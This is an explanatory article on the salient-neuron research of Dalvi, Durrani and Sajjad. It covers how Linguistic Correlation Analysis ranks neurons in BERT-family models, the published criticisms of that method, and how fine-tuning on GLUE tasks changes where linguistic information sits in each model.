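# Salient neurons and fine-tuning in the work of Fahim Dalvi, Nadir Durrani and Hassan Sajjad

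## What are salient neurons, and how are they found?

A language model turns each word of its input into long lists of numbers. Fahim Dalvi, Nadir Durrani and Hassan Sajjad developed a method for finding which of those numbers carry information about grammar and meaning, such as whether a word is a noun or names a person. They call each number a neuron, and they call the small group most useful for predicting a property that property's salient neurons. They applied the method to models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training for one particular task, to see how this training affects the models' linguistic knowledge.

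### The authors and their papers

The three worked together at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Doha. The website of their joint project, NeuroX, lists Durrani as a senior scientist and Dalvi as a senior software engineer at the institute, and Sajjad as an associate professor at Dalhousie University in Canada.

Their method first appeared in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), a paper by Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues for the AAAI conference of January 2019. They applied it to translation systems and language models built from recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) extended it to models such as BERT and XLNet, which had by then become the usual starting point for language applications. Durrani,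 Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) studied fine-tuning in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023) combined the method, its tests and the fine-tuning results in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, a long article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

Dalvi and colleagues study single neurons partly because, as they argued in the AAAI paper, interpreting neural networks matters for trust in AI systems and for ethical decision-making. The 2023 article names fairness, trust and accountability as reasons. The work also has potential practical uses. Someone who knows which neurons carry gender or politeness could try to correct a bias or steer the output, for instance by making a translation system choose the formal German "Sie" over the familiar "du". Removing neurons found to matter little could also make the model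 smaller.

These four papers mostly present such uses as reasons for the research rather than as results. Dalvi and colleagues left them for the research community to explore, although NeuroX also lists a separate 2019 paper, led by Anthony Bau, on controlling neurons in translation systems. Shrinking a model is awkward in principle because, as Durrani and colleagues noted in 2020, setting an unimportant neuron in a low layer to zero also disturbs the important neurons in the layers above it.

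Dalvi has since returned to the question of what fine-tuning changes, this time studying features instead of single neurons. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google model already trained to follow instructions, with a version trained further using SimPO, a method that pushes a model towards preferred answers. They used a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that learns one shared set of features for two models, so that researchers can see which features belong more to one model than the other. Features for following instructions rose by 151.7 per cent and features for managing hallucinations fell by 68.5 per cent. These categories are less firm than the grammatical ones in the earlier papers, because Boughorbel and colleagues had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, name each feature after reading the texts that activated it most.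 The paper's stated aim, to compare models more transparently, is similar to that of the earlier work.

Dalvi's other recent work is about building models. *Fanar 2.0 Released!* (2025), a post on Dalvi's website, announced an Arabic-focused platform for text, speech, images and video. Dalvi and Durrani both co-wrote its technical report, *Fanar 2.0* (2026), with Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues.

### Layers, representations and fine-tuning

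The fine-tuning studies use BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. BERT was trained to predict hidden words in general text, and RoBERTa is a later variant of it. XLNet was trained to predict words one after another, in varying orders. All three models are small by the standards of 2026.

Each model processes a sentence in stages called layers. The base versions have 13, counting the embedding layer, which is layer 0. Each layer produces 768 numbers for every word, which form the word's representation at that layer. From layer 1 on, the representation depends on the whole sentence, so the same word gets different numbers in different contexts.

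The models split many words into pieces before processing them. BERT, for example, splits "Mauritians" into "ma", "uri", "tian" and "s". Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad use the numbers for the last piece to represent the whole word.

What might such numbers contain? The 2023 article uses the sentence "Musharraf meets Vajpayee in the city of Islamabad", in which every word has several labels at once. For the first three words they are:

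| Word | Part of speech | Semantic tag | Chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musharraf | NP (proper noun) | PER (person) | B-NP (a noun phrase begins) |
| meets | VBZ (verb, third person singular) | ENS (event) | B-VP (a verb phrase begins) |
| Vajpayee | NP (proper noun) | PER (person) | B-NP (a noun phrase begins) |

Part-of-speech (POS) tagging assigns the labels in the second column, and semantic tagging assigns those in the third. Chunking divides the sentence into phrases. The label for the first word of a phrase starts with "B", and the labels for the words that continue it start with "I", so in "the city", "the" is labelled B-NP and "city" is labelled I-NP. The group took labelled sentences for these tasks from collections such as the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of English with grammatical annotation.

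Nobody gives BERT these labels during its general training. A model in that state is the pre-trained or baseline model. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task and adjusts the model's internal weights to suit it. The papers also call this transfer learning. Their tasks come from GLUE, a collection of English tests that ask for one answer per sentence or pair of sentences. Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi fine-tuned each model separately on six of them:

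- SST-2: is the sentiment of a sentence positive or negative?
- MNLI and RTE: does one sentence follow from another?
- QNLI: does a sentence contain the answer to a question?
- MRPC: do two sentences say the same thing?
- STS-B: how similar in meaning are two sentences?

None of the six tasks involves labeling parts of speech. A model may need grammar to solve them, or it may manage with less grammatical knowledge than it had before fine-tuning, so the effect of fine-tuning on that knowledge has to be measured.

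### Probes

The measurements use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label such as VBZ from a word's representation. The language model stays frozen while the probe trains. If the probe does well on words that were not in its training data, the representation must hold enough information for a simple calculation to recover the label.

A probe might do well because it has memorised that "the" is always a determiner, in which case its accuracy reveals little about the model. To guard against this, the group adopted a check from John Hewitt and Percy Liang. The group also trains the probe on a control task, in which each distinct word is given a random label and the labels are as frequent as in the real task, so the probe can do well only by memorising. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, and a high value suggests that the probe is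 not relying on memory alone.

Applying a probe to one layer at a time gives a score for each layer. Finding individual neurons takes more work and requires deciding what counts as a neuron.

### What counts as a neuron

In a footnote to the 2020 paper, Durrani and colleagues define a neuron as "one dimension in a high-dimensional representation". They use the term however complicated the calculation behind the number is, so it also covers what comes out of a transformer block, the kind of layer that makes up these models. A neuron is therefore one of the 768 numbers a layer outputs, such as the one at position 300 in the output of layer 4.

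Many other researchers use the word "neuron" differently. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe the usual neuron of a feed-forward network as a unit that multiplies each number it receives from other units by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function. Each layer of a transformer has such units in its feed-forward module. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) uses "neurons" in this sense, for the values that come out of the activation function, before another matrix turns them into the module's output.

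A hidden unit performs one identifiable step of a calculation, whereas a position in a layer's output, such as position 300, is the result of everything the layer has done. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad use "neuron" to mean an output position, so a salient neuron in their sense shows where a probe can read a property, but not which part of the layer computed it.

The group's survey, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), defines a neuron more broadly, as a single dimension of the output of any component. By this definition, a BERT layer has 768 neurons, and an attention head, a smaller component inside the layer, has 64. The fine-tuning experiments use only the layer outputs.

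### Linguistic Correlation Analysis

The method is called Linguistic Correlation Analysis (LCA). It first joins the outputs of all 13 layers end to end, which gives each word 13 × 768 = 9,984 numbers. It then ranks the neurons from all layers together, which shows how many of the top neurons come from each layer.

Next comes a linear probe on these 9,984 numbers. For every tag the probe has one weight per neuron. It multiplies each neuron's value by its weight and adds up the products, which gives a score for the tag, and it converts the scores into probabilities. If z stands for the word's numbers and θₜ for the weights of tag t, then

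P(t | word) = exp(θₜ · z) / Σₛ exp(θₛ · z),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all tags s. Dalvi and colleagues chose a linear probe because its weights are open to direct inspection. In a more elaborate classifier the influence of a single neuron would be much harder to isolate.

Training looks for the weights that make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

−Σ log P(tag | word) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

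The first term penalises low probabilities for the correct tags. A word adds about 0.1 to the loss if its correct tag gets a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if that probability is only 0.1. The other two terms penalise large weights. ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values (the L1 penalty), ‖θ‖₂² is the sum of their squares (the L2 penalty), and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each counts. Statisticians call the combination elastic-net regularisation.

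The L1 penalty drives many weights to zero and leaves large weights on a few specialised neurons. The L2 penalty spreads weight over neurons that carry similar information. If two neurons have identical values and the probe needs a total weight of 1 from the pair, the L1 penalty is the same whether all the weight is on one neuron (1 + 0) or split evenly (0.5 + 0.5). The L2 penalty is smaller for the split, since 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 while 1² + 0² = 1. L1 alone could therefore drop one of the two neurons from the ranking even though it is as informative as the other. Dalvi and colleagues wanted both penalties because they expected to find both specialised neurons and groups of neurons that carry similar information.

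### Choosing the two penalties

The ranking depends on λ₁ and λ₂ because they shape the weights that produce it. In the AAAI paper the group picked both values by hand after trying a grid of them on English POS tagging. Without penalties the probe scored 94.01 per cent. Setting only λ₁ to 0.001 lowered the score to 82.80, while setting only λ₂ to 0.001 lowered it just slightly, to 93.71. The group used 0.00001 for both in all their experiments.

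By 2020 they had come to regard the manual choice as cumbersome and prone to error, and they replaced it with an automatic search. For each pair of values it trains a probe, ranks the neurons and computes

S(λ₁, λ₂) = α(Aₜ − A_b) − β(A_z − A_l).

Aₜ is the probe's accuracy when it keeps only the top 20 per cent of the ranking and all other neurons are set to zero. A_b is its accuracy with only the bottom 20 per cent. A_z is the accuracy of a probe trained on all neurons without any penalty, and A_l is the accuracy on all neurons with the penalties being tested. Both α and β are 0.5. The pair of penalties with the highest score is selected.

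The first bracket is larger when the top neurons give much higher accuracy than the bottom ones, and the second subtracts the accuracy lost to the penalties. As an invented example, suppose a mild pair of penalties gives 90 per cent accuracy with the top neurons, 20 with the bottom ones and 95 with all of them, against 96 without penalties. Its score is 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 1 = 34.5. A pair with a very strong L1 penalty might give 60, 15 and 62, for a score of 0.5 × 45 − 0.5 × 34 = 5.5. Durrani and colleagues had seen this second pattern in practice, when a probe with a high λ₁ selected a few very focused neurons and performed badly.

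The 2023 article describes the search inconsistently, which could confuse anyone trying to repeat it. Its pseudocode trains new probes for the top and bottom groups, but its text, like that of the 2020 paper, describes keeping the trained probe and setting the other neurons to zero.

### From weights to a ranking

Once the penalties are fixed, LCA sorts the neurons for each tag by the absolute value of their weights. It ignores the sign because a strongly negative weight is as informative as a strongly positive one. In XLNet, for example, Durrani and colleagues found a neuron in layer 2 that takes negative values on people's names.

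The method then merges the separate lists into one ranking for the whole task, using the weight mass of each tag, which is the sum of the absolute values of all its weights. It starts with a small share of the mass, perhaps 1 per cent, and takes for each tag the fewest neurons that together reach that share. These neurons go at the top of the ranking. The method then raises the share in steps to 100 per cent, each time appending the neurons that are not yet in the ranking. Because every tag contributes at every step, the best neurons for a rare tag also rank near the top.

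A model with four neurons and two tags is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the probe has these absolute weights:

| Tag | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Verb | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The mass of each tag is 1. At a share of 50 per cent, neuron 1 is enough for nouns (0.6) and neuron 2 is enough for verbs (0.5), so these two neurons come first in the ranking. At 80 per cent, nouns also need neuron 3 (0.6 + 0.2) and verbs also need neuron 4 (0.5 + 0.3), so neurons 3 and 4 come next.

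The size of the steps affects the order. With a jump from 50 to 80 per cent, neurons 3 and 4 are added together, so they are tied. In steps of 1 per cent, neuron 4 is added at 51 per cent, as soon as neuron 2 no longer suffices for verbs, and neuron 3 at 61 per cent. Neurons 1 and 2 remain tied because both are added in the first step. According to the documentation of NeuroX, the group's software for the method, the order of neurons within a step is arbitrary and finer steps make the ranking more accurate.

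### From a ranking to salient neurons

To decide how many of the top-ranked neurons count as salient, the group starts with the accuracy of the probe that uses all 9,984 neurons, which they call the Oracle. They train a new probe on the top 1 per cent of the ranking, about 100 neurons, then another on the top 2 per cent, and so on, until a probe comes within one percentage point of the Oracle. If the full probe scores 96.2 per cent, the salient set is the first group of neurons to reach 95.2. In 2020 they used a stricter margin of half a point.

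Retraining makes this different from the zeroing in the search for λ₁ and λ₂. In that search, the probe keeps the weights it learned with every neuron present, so it may fail because it depended on neurons that were zeroed. Each new probe can instead learn weights suited to the neurons it has, so the result better measures how much information those neurons hold.

The papers call the result a minimal set, but it is minimal only for this one ranking. Searching all possible subsets of 9,984 neurons is infeasible, so Durrani and colleagues used the probe's weights to rank the neurons. A different set of the same size might do equally well if the model has redundancy, that is, if many different groups of neurons contain the same information.

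## How far can the ranking be trusted, and what does it show before fine-tuning?

LCA produces a ranking for any property, even if no neurons really matter more than others. Durrani and colleagues therefore tested the ranking in two main ways. They set neurons to zero in a trained probe, and the top neurons looked indispensable. They also trained new probes on small groups of neurons, but almost any group did nearly as well as the same number of top neurons.

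### Setting neurons to zero

The first test is an ablation, in which the researchers train the probe on all 9,984 neurons, then set all but 20 per cent of them to zero without retraining it. On POS tagging with BERT, the probe labels 96.16 per cent of words correctly with every neuron. It scores 90.16 with the top 20 per cent of the ranking, 28.45 with a random 20 per cent and 16.86 with the bottom 20 per cent. With XLNet, the order is the same: 92.28 for the top neurons, 58.17 for the random ones and 44.64 for the bottom ones.

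The probe clearly relies on the neurons that LCA ranks highly. However, the gap between top and bottom neurons is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search for λ₁ and λ₂ favours penalties that make this gap large. Durrani and colleagues used the same figure of 20 per cent, which they call arbitrary, both in the search and to test the ranking. The random neurons make a fairer comparison because the search does not use them.

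### Training new probes

The second test uses a new probe for each group of neurons. For POS tagging and semantic tagging, a probe that uses the top 5 per cent of neurons (499 of 9,984) comes within one point of the probe that uses all of them. Chunking requires 10 per cent, and supertagging, which labels syntax much more finely with 1,272 tags, requires 15 per cent. The number of neurons needed depends on the margin. In their 2020 paper, Durrani and colleagues needed about 400 neurons for POS tagging with a margin of half a point, and only 250 with a margin of two points.

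Selectivity also rises. For BERT on POS tagging, it goes from 14.49 with all neurons to 31.84 with the top 5 per cent. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the score on the control task, where the labels are random. This score is about 82 per cent with all neurons and 64 per cent with the top ones. Durrani and colleagues take the smaller probe's lower memorisation as a sign that the selection works. But the smaller probe also has far fewer weights to memorise with, about 22,000 instead of 439,000. They give no selectivity for random groups of the same size, so the ranking may have little to do with the rise.

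They measured the accuracy of random and bottom groups after retraining. The table shows BERT's results in both tests. Each group contains 20 per cent of all neurons in the zeroing test, and 5 per cent (10 per cent for chunking) in the retraining test.

| Neurons | POS, zeroing | POS, retraining | Semantic, zeroing | Semantic, retraining | Chunking, zeroing | Chunking, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
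| All | 96.16 | 96.16 | 92.11 | 92.11 | 95.01 | 95.09 |
| Top | 90.16 | 95.92 | 84.32 | 92.18 | 89.01 | 94.99 |
| Random | 28.45 | 94.12 | 64.28 | 90.01 | 75.83 | 92.57 |
| Bottom | 16.86 | 93.20 | 59.02 | 90.00 | 66.82 | 91.60 |

After retraining, the random groups come within three points of the top groups in all three models. Even the lowest-ranked neurons in BERT support 93.20 per cent accuracy on POS tagging. The full probe does well on random labels, so some of this accuracy may come from recognising individual words.

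### Why the two tests disagree

An invented example shows how the same neuron can look useless in one test and sufficient in the other. Suppose neuron A has the value 1 on nouns, neuron B has the value 0.5 on nouns, and both are 0 on all other words. A probe has learned a weight of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, and it calls a word a noun if its score exceeds 0.5. A noun then scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.

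If A is zero, a noun scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the probe misses every noun. A new probe trained on B alone can learn a weight of 2, which brings the score back to 1, so it finds every noun. B ranks below A although it separates nouns from other words just as well.

A high rank therefore means only that the probe gave a neuron a large weight when it could also use all the others. Many other neurons may encode the same property.

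Durrani and colleagues also conclude that the models are highly redundant. In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues cite an earlier study by the group that classed 85 per cent of the neurons in pre-trained models as redundant. They attribute redundancy partly to dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and so encourages a model to spread information across its neurons. Redundancy makes a model robust, but it also makes a single concept harder to isolate and control.

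### Where the salient neurons are

The ranking still shows which neurons a probe relies on most when it has access to the whole model. Neurons for predicting suffixes, such as the "s" of "meets", are mostly in the first two layers. Durrani and colleagues suggest that these layers rebuild words that the model has split into pieces. Neurons for parts of speech are also mostly in the lower layers, at least in XLNet and RoBERTa. For supertagging, more of the salient neurons are in higher layers, and in those two models the final layer contains most of them.

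BERT fits this pattern less well. Nearly all of its layers contribute neurons for POS and semantic tagging, and its higher layers contribute a larger share only for the more syntactic tasks. In XLNet, the salient neurons for a task are concentrated in a few layers, and the embedding layer contributes almost none. Durrani and colleagues found in 2020 that XLNet's neurons are also more specialised, with a typical neuron serving one label, while in other models neurons are shared between several labels.

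Some labels need far fewer neurons than others. Closed classes such as determiners ("the", for example), which rarely gain new words, need as few as 10. Nouns and verbs occur in more varied contexts and need many more. Some neurons seem to respond to a single category. One in layer 2 of BERT is most active on years such as 1897 and 1918. Others are harder to label. Durrani and colleagues list a neuron in layer 1 of XLNet under third-person singular verbs, but the words that activate it most include "installments" as well as "achieves" and "drops", so it may respond to a final "s".

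A layer with few salient neurons may still hold plenty of information about the property, because the probe may have found the same information elsewhere. The layer counts also depend on the scale of the neurons' values, because LCA ranks neurons by weight, and a neuron with values ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the score. Sajjad and colleagues note that the variance of neurons differs strikingly between layers and recommend putting neurons on a common scale before probing. The description of LCA in the 2023 article does not include this step.

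The article also covers multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa in English, German and French. Salient neurons are distributed across layers in a similar way in all three languages, and redundancy is at least as strong. On English POS tagging, multilingual BERT scores 94.48 with all neurons and the same when the probe is retrained on only the lowest-ranked 5 per cent. For grammatical relations between pairs of words, such as subject and verb, most salient neurons are in layers 4 and 5, so not all syntactic information is near the top of the network.

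### Is the probe good, or the ranking?

Yonatan Belinkov, who co-wrote the 2020 paper with the group, later questioned this way of evaluating neurons. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) argued that judging a ranking by the accuracy of the probe that produced it confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. Because accuracy depends on both, it can be high with badly chosen neurons or low with well-chosen ones.

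To separate the two, they compared three rankings. One was a slightly modified LCA. The second came from a Gaussian probe, which assumes that each neuron's values follow a bell curve and adds the most helpful neurons one at a time. The third, Probeless, was their own and needs no probe. It computes the average value of each neuron for each label and ranks the neurons by

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|,

where q(z) is the average for label z and the sum runs over pairs of labels. If one neuron averages 0.9 on singular nouns and 0.1 on plural ones, it ranks above another that averages 0.5 and 0.4.

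The experiments used multilingual BERT, nine languages and 13 grammatical attributes such as tense, gender and number. Antverg and Belinkov looked at layers 2, 7 and 12 separately, which gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. For each combination, they ran both the linear and the Gaussian probe with all three rankings, the reversed rankings and a random one.

In almost half of the combinations, every ranking did better than random order and random order did better than every reversed ranking, as expected. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear probe did with its own best neurons, and sometimes the Gaussian probe failed and the opposite happened. The Gaussian probe also had lower selectivity, so some of its success came from memorising words.

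The results for LCA were mixed. With small groups of neurons, the linear probe did better using the Gaussian ranking than its own, but with larger groups its own ranking was better. The objection weakens comparisons between methods more than it weakens the group's own tests of top, random and bottom neurons, because those tests use the same kind of probe throughout. Antverg and Belinkov also found that, in most combinations of probe and ranking, the probe did better with the top-ranked neurons than with random ones.

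Antverg and Belinkov modified LCA to sort neurons by their average absolute weight across all labels, because the original procedure gives each label an equal share of the top places even if one label has few important neurons. Their version worked better in early experiments. But Durrani and colleagues report that choosing neurons by "weight magnitude" gave 67.89 per cent in the zeroing test for BERT on POS tagging, far below LCA's 90.16. They describe that baseline too briefly for readers to tell whether the two findings conflict.

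### Does the model use the information?

The second objection, which applies to every result so far, is that a probe can show that a representation encodes a word's tense even if the model never uses that information to predict a word. Antverg and Belinkov tested this in English, Spanish and French by changing the selected neurons, letting the remaining layers run, and checking which word the model predicted.

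Setting about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, left the output unchanged in most cases. When the output did change, the model mostly produced common words such as "and", or stray punctuation.

A second kind of change worked much better. To turn a word with label z into one with label z′, they shifted each selected neuron h towards its average for the new label:

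h ← h + α(q(z′) − q(z)).

The factor α is 8 for the top neuron and falls for neurons further down the ranking. An intervention counted as a success when the model produced the same word with a different value of the attribute. For tense, replacing "makes" with "made" is a success, but replacing it with "prepared" is not. Shifting 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 succeeded for 37 per cent of predictions, while zeroing the same neurons never succeeded.

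Probeless was usually the best ranking by this measure, and LCA the second best. For Spanish number in layer 12, Probeless reached 40 per cent and LCA 23. LCA was ahead for English tense in the same layer, with 51 per cent against 46, but it needed 60 neurons and Probeless only 30. The two were about level in XLM-RoBERTa. Neurons from LCA's ranking therefore influence the output in many cases, although a probe found them without reference to it.

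The comparison also suits Probeless, because Probeless selects the neurons whose average activations differ most between labels, and the intervention shifts each neuron in proportion to that difference. Another ranking could include neurons that matter as much to the model but are shifted less in this test.

### The group's response

Durrani and colleagues added Probeless to the 2023 article as a baseline. They trained new linear probes on its top neurons, using the same number of neurons as for LCA. For BERT, Probeless scored below LCA on POS tagging (95.45 per cent against 95.92), semantic tagging (90.87 against 92.18) and chunking (90.36 against 94.99).

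This comparison again rests on the accuracy of a linear probe, so it does not answer either objection. On chunking, for example, random neurons from BERT reached 92.57 per cent after retraining, more than Probeless's selection. Probeless scores each neuron separately and may pick many that carry the same information, while a random group is more varied. This redundancy is a drawback for training a classifier, but it does not show that Probeless chose neurons the model does not use.

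Durrani and colleagues acknowledge that most work on neurons, including their own, only shows what the representations encode, and that whether the model uses that information in prediction "has been largely unanswered". They left the connection between encoding and use for future work.

Dalvi, Durrani and Sajjad then helped write a broader comparison, *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023), in which they also accept much of the first objection. They call probe accuracy a poor measure of a ranking. They trained probes to tell words with a given part of speech from other words, and probes using 100 random neurons from one layer of BERT reached an average accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.98 for the best method.

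Since nobody knows the correct neurons for a concept, they compared six methods by how much each agreed with the others. On a score that gives more weight to agreement about the highest-ranked neurons, Probeless came first with 0.532 and LCA second with 0.514, while a random ranking scored 0.021. LCA and Probeless shared up to 66 per cent of their top neurons, which is reassuring because the two methods work so differently. LCA was less consistent in the last layer. For BERT, its score fell from 0.544 in layer 6 to 0.391 in layer 12, while Probeless's fell only from 0.550 to 0.515.

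Agreement between methods is a limited test of a ranking. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that several similar methods can outvote a different one that is right, and two of the six methods differ from LCA only in their penalties. The methods could also agree on neurons that encode a property but do not affect the model's predictions.

### Are single neurons a good unit?

All these rankings assume that it makes sense to study neurons one by one. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the common argument against this. Many neurons respond to several unrelated patterns, which researchers usually explain by superposition, meaning that a model represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons. On this view, the proper units to study are features, which are directions that combine many neurons. Researchers often find them with sparse autoencoders,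 auxiliary networks that split a representation into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

Recent experiments support a narrower role for neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest part of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that makes a verb agree with its subject. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better.

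Those neurons, however, are hidden units inside the feed-forward modules, whereas LCA ranks output positions. When Arora and colleagues used the modules' output positions instead, they needed about 100 times as many. They attribute this to the activation function, which acts on each hidden unit separately and so encourages features to align with single units. A matrix then mixes the units to form the output, and nothing comparable encourages a feature to align with one output position. BERT's feed-forward modules have the same basic design, so the output positions LCA ranks are probably less natural units of analysis than hidden neurons.

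In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched the same Llama model for groups of hidden neurons that recur across ten million prompts. They did not name any linguistic property in advance, but many of the groups they found handle grammar or word forms. One group detects the adverb ending "-ly" with eight neurons in the first two layers. LCA similarly finds neurons for suffixes in the lowest layers of BERT and XLNet.

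Another group, made up of six neurons in six layers, promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured its effect by the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after a change, which is 0 if the predictions stay the same. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99. When they instead kept the six, along with four neurons that rank among the most important for more than a fifth of all prompts, and removed every other hidden neuron in those layers, the median was only 0.053.

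Removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage because the others compensated. So redundancy also occurs among neurons that the model demonstrably uses, and testing one neuron at a time would have missed this group. Such compact groups explain only part of what the model does. They accounted for at least one layer's contribution to the prediction for 10.3 per cent of new prompts.

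## What changes in the layers and neurons when a model is fine-tuned?

After fine-tuning, probes detect grammar in most of BERT's layers as accurately as before. In RoBERTa and XLNet, their accuracy falls sharply in the upper layers, and more of the salient neurons are in the lower layers than before. Durrani and colleagues reported both results in 2021, and their 2023 article repeats the neuron results with some different numbers.

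### The experiments

Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on each of the six GLUE tasks and compared the resulting 18 models with the three pre-trained ones. They froze each model and probed it for POS tagging, semantic tagging and chunking. They trained some probes on a single layer and others on the whole network, and used the weights of the whole-network probes to rank neurons with LCA.

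The POS probes were trained on 36,557 sentences with 44 tags, the semantic probes on 36,928 sentences with 73 tags, and the chunking probes on only 8,881 sentences with 22 tags. Training ran for ten epochs for every probe.

The group ranked the neurons of each model separately, so a neuron in the top 5 per cent before fine-tuning may rank anywhere afterwards. The group compared the number of salient neurons in each layer and did not track individual neurons.

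For each model and task, they made three fine-tuning runs with identical settings, which the 2023 article says was to find the best-performing model. Neither paper reports how much the runs differed, so readers cannot tell whether a second XLNet trained on the same task would have given similar results. Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) offer some reassurance for BERT in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*. They repeated several randomly chosen experiments three times, and probe accuracy stayed within one point. They did not study XLNet or RoBERTa, where the changes are largest.

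### Accuracy by layer

In BERT, probe accuracy stays at the baseline up to layer 9. In higher layers it drops by an amount that varies by task, most clearly after fine-tuning on SST-2 and QNLI. MNLI is the exception, as accuracy starts to decline between layers 5 and 7.

In RoBERTa and XLNet the decline begins as early as layer 5 and is much larger. Durrani and colleagues report drops of more than 35 per cent in RoBERTa and more than 70 per cent in XLNet. They do not specify whether these are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy, but the difference is small. With a drop of 70, a layer that started at 95 per cent would end at 25 per cent on the first reading and 28.5 per cent on the second. No layer of either model quite reaches the baseline after fine-tuning. Durrani and colleagues put this shortfall at under 2 per cent, which can only refer to the better layers.

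They show the individual layer scores only in graphs, and the 2023 article omits the layer probes. An independent study by Mehrafarin and colleagues supports the result for BERT. They probed the model with tasks about whole sentences, such as detecting whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. After fine-tuning on MNLI, accuracy on this task was 2.0 points below the baseline at layer 2, 7.9 points below at layer 7 and 19.5 points below at layer 12. After SST-2, the losses were 0.7, 2.3 and 5.8 points. Here too, the losses grow towards the top layer and extend further down after MNLI. The layer 2 figures are weak evidence, however, because the pre-trained model scores only 53.6 per cent there, and guessing would score about 50.

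### Top and bottom neurons

The next table, from the 2023 article, gives the POS accuracy of new probes trained on the top and bottom 5 per cent of each model's neurons. The tasks are in order of training set size, smallest first.

| Fine-tuned on | BERT top | BERT bottom | RoBERTa top | RoBERTa bottom | XLNet top | XLNet bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 95.92 | 93.20 | 96.48 | 93.21 | 96.49 | 91.20 |
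| RTE | 95.93 | 93.11 | 95.63 | 90.42 | 95.24 | 87.96 |
| MRPC | 95.91 | 93.13 | 95.23 | 91.11 | 95.24 | 78.83 |
| STS-B | 95.94 | 93.12 | 95.76 | 85.91 | 95.15 | 88.14 |
| SST-2 | 95.92 | 93.38 | 95.67 | 60.43 | 95.02 | 35.22 |
| QNLI | 96.09 | 93.47 | 95.81 | 84.31 | 94.71 | 10.39 |
| MNLI | 95.81 | 93.03 | 95.45 | 84.85 | 94.93 | 41.13 |

The top neurons hardly change. They score at most 1.8 points below the baseline across all three linguistic tasks and all 18 fine-tuned models. Even in the XLNet model trained on QNLI, a probe can label 94.71 per cent of words correctly from about 500 neurons, so fine-tuning has not removed this information from the model as a whole.

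Fine-tuning affects the bottom neurons very differently from model to model. In BERT, their accuracy stays within half a point of the baseline on all three linguistic tasks and is sometimes slightly above it. In RoBERTa, accuracy drops most after fine-tuning on SST-2, from 93.21 to 60.43 on POS tagging and from 90.70 to 60.73 on semantic tagging. XLNet loses more than half its accuracy on both tasks after fine-tuning on SST-2, QNLI or MNLI.

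Durrani and colleagues conclude that information in RoBERTa and XLNet becomes less distributed and less redundant across the network after fine-tuning. Their test supports this only for the lowest-ranked neurons. They trained probes on random groups of neurons from the pre-trained models, but not from the fine-tuned ones. A random 5 per cent would include neurons from every layer and might still do well.

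In 2021 Durrani and colleagues conjectured that BERT is so stable because its linguistic knowledge is more redundant to begin with. They suggested that XLNet's knowledge is concentrated in fewer places, so fine-tuning is more likely to overwrite what the new task does not need. This explanation fits XLNet's POS figures, but RoBERTa's are hard to reconcile with it. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa's bottom neurons did almost exactly as well as BERT's on POS tagging (93.21 and 93.20), yet they lost over 30 points after fine-tuning on SST-2. On chunking, XLNet's bottom neurons started slightly ahead of BERT's, with 92.35 against 91.60. If redundancy protects BERT, it is a kind that this test does not measure.

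### An accuracy that is too low

The most striking number in the table, 10.39 per cent for XLNet after QNLI, is hard to take at face value, because a probe that learned nothing from its neurons could probably score higher by giving every word the most common tag. The blog post *nltk default tagger conll2000 tag* (2011) counts the tags in a corpus of text from the *Wall Street Journal*, the newspaper on which the Penn Treebank is also based. Singular common nouns (NN) account for 36,789 of 259,104 tokens, or 14.2 per cent. The share in the group's own test set may differ a little, but probably not enough to bring it down to 10.39 per cent.

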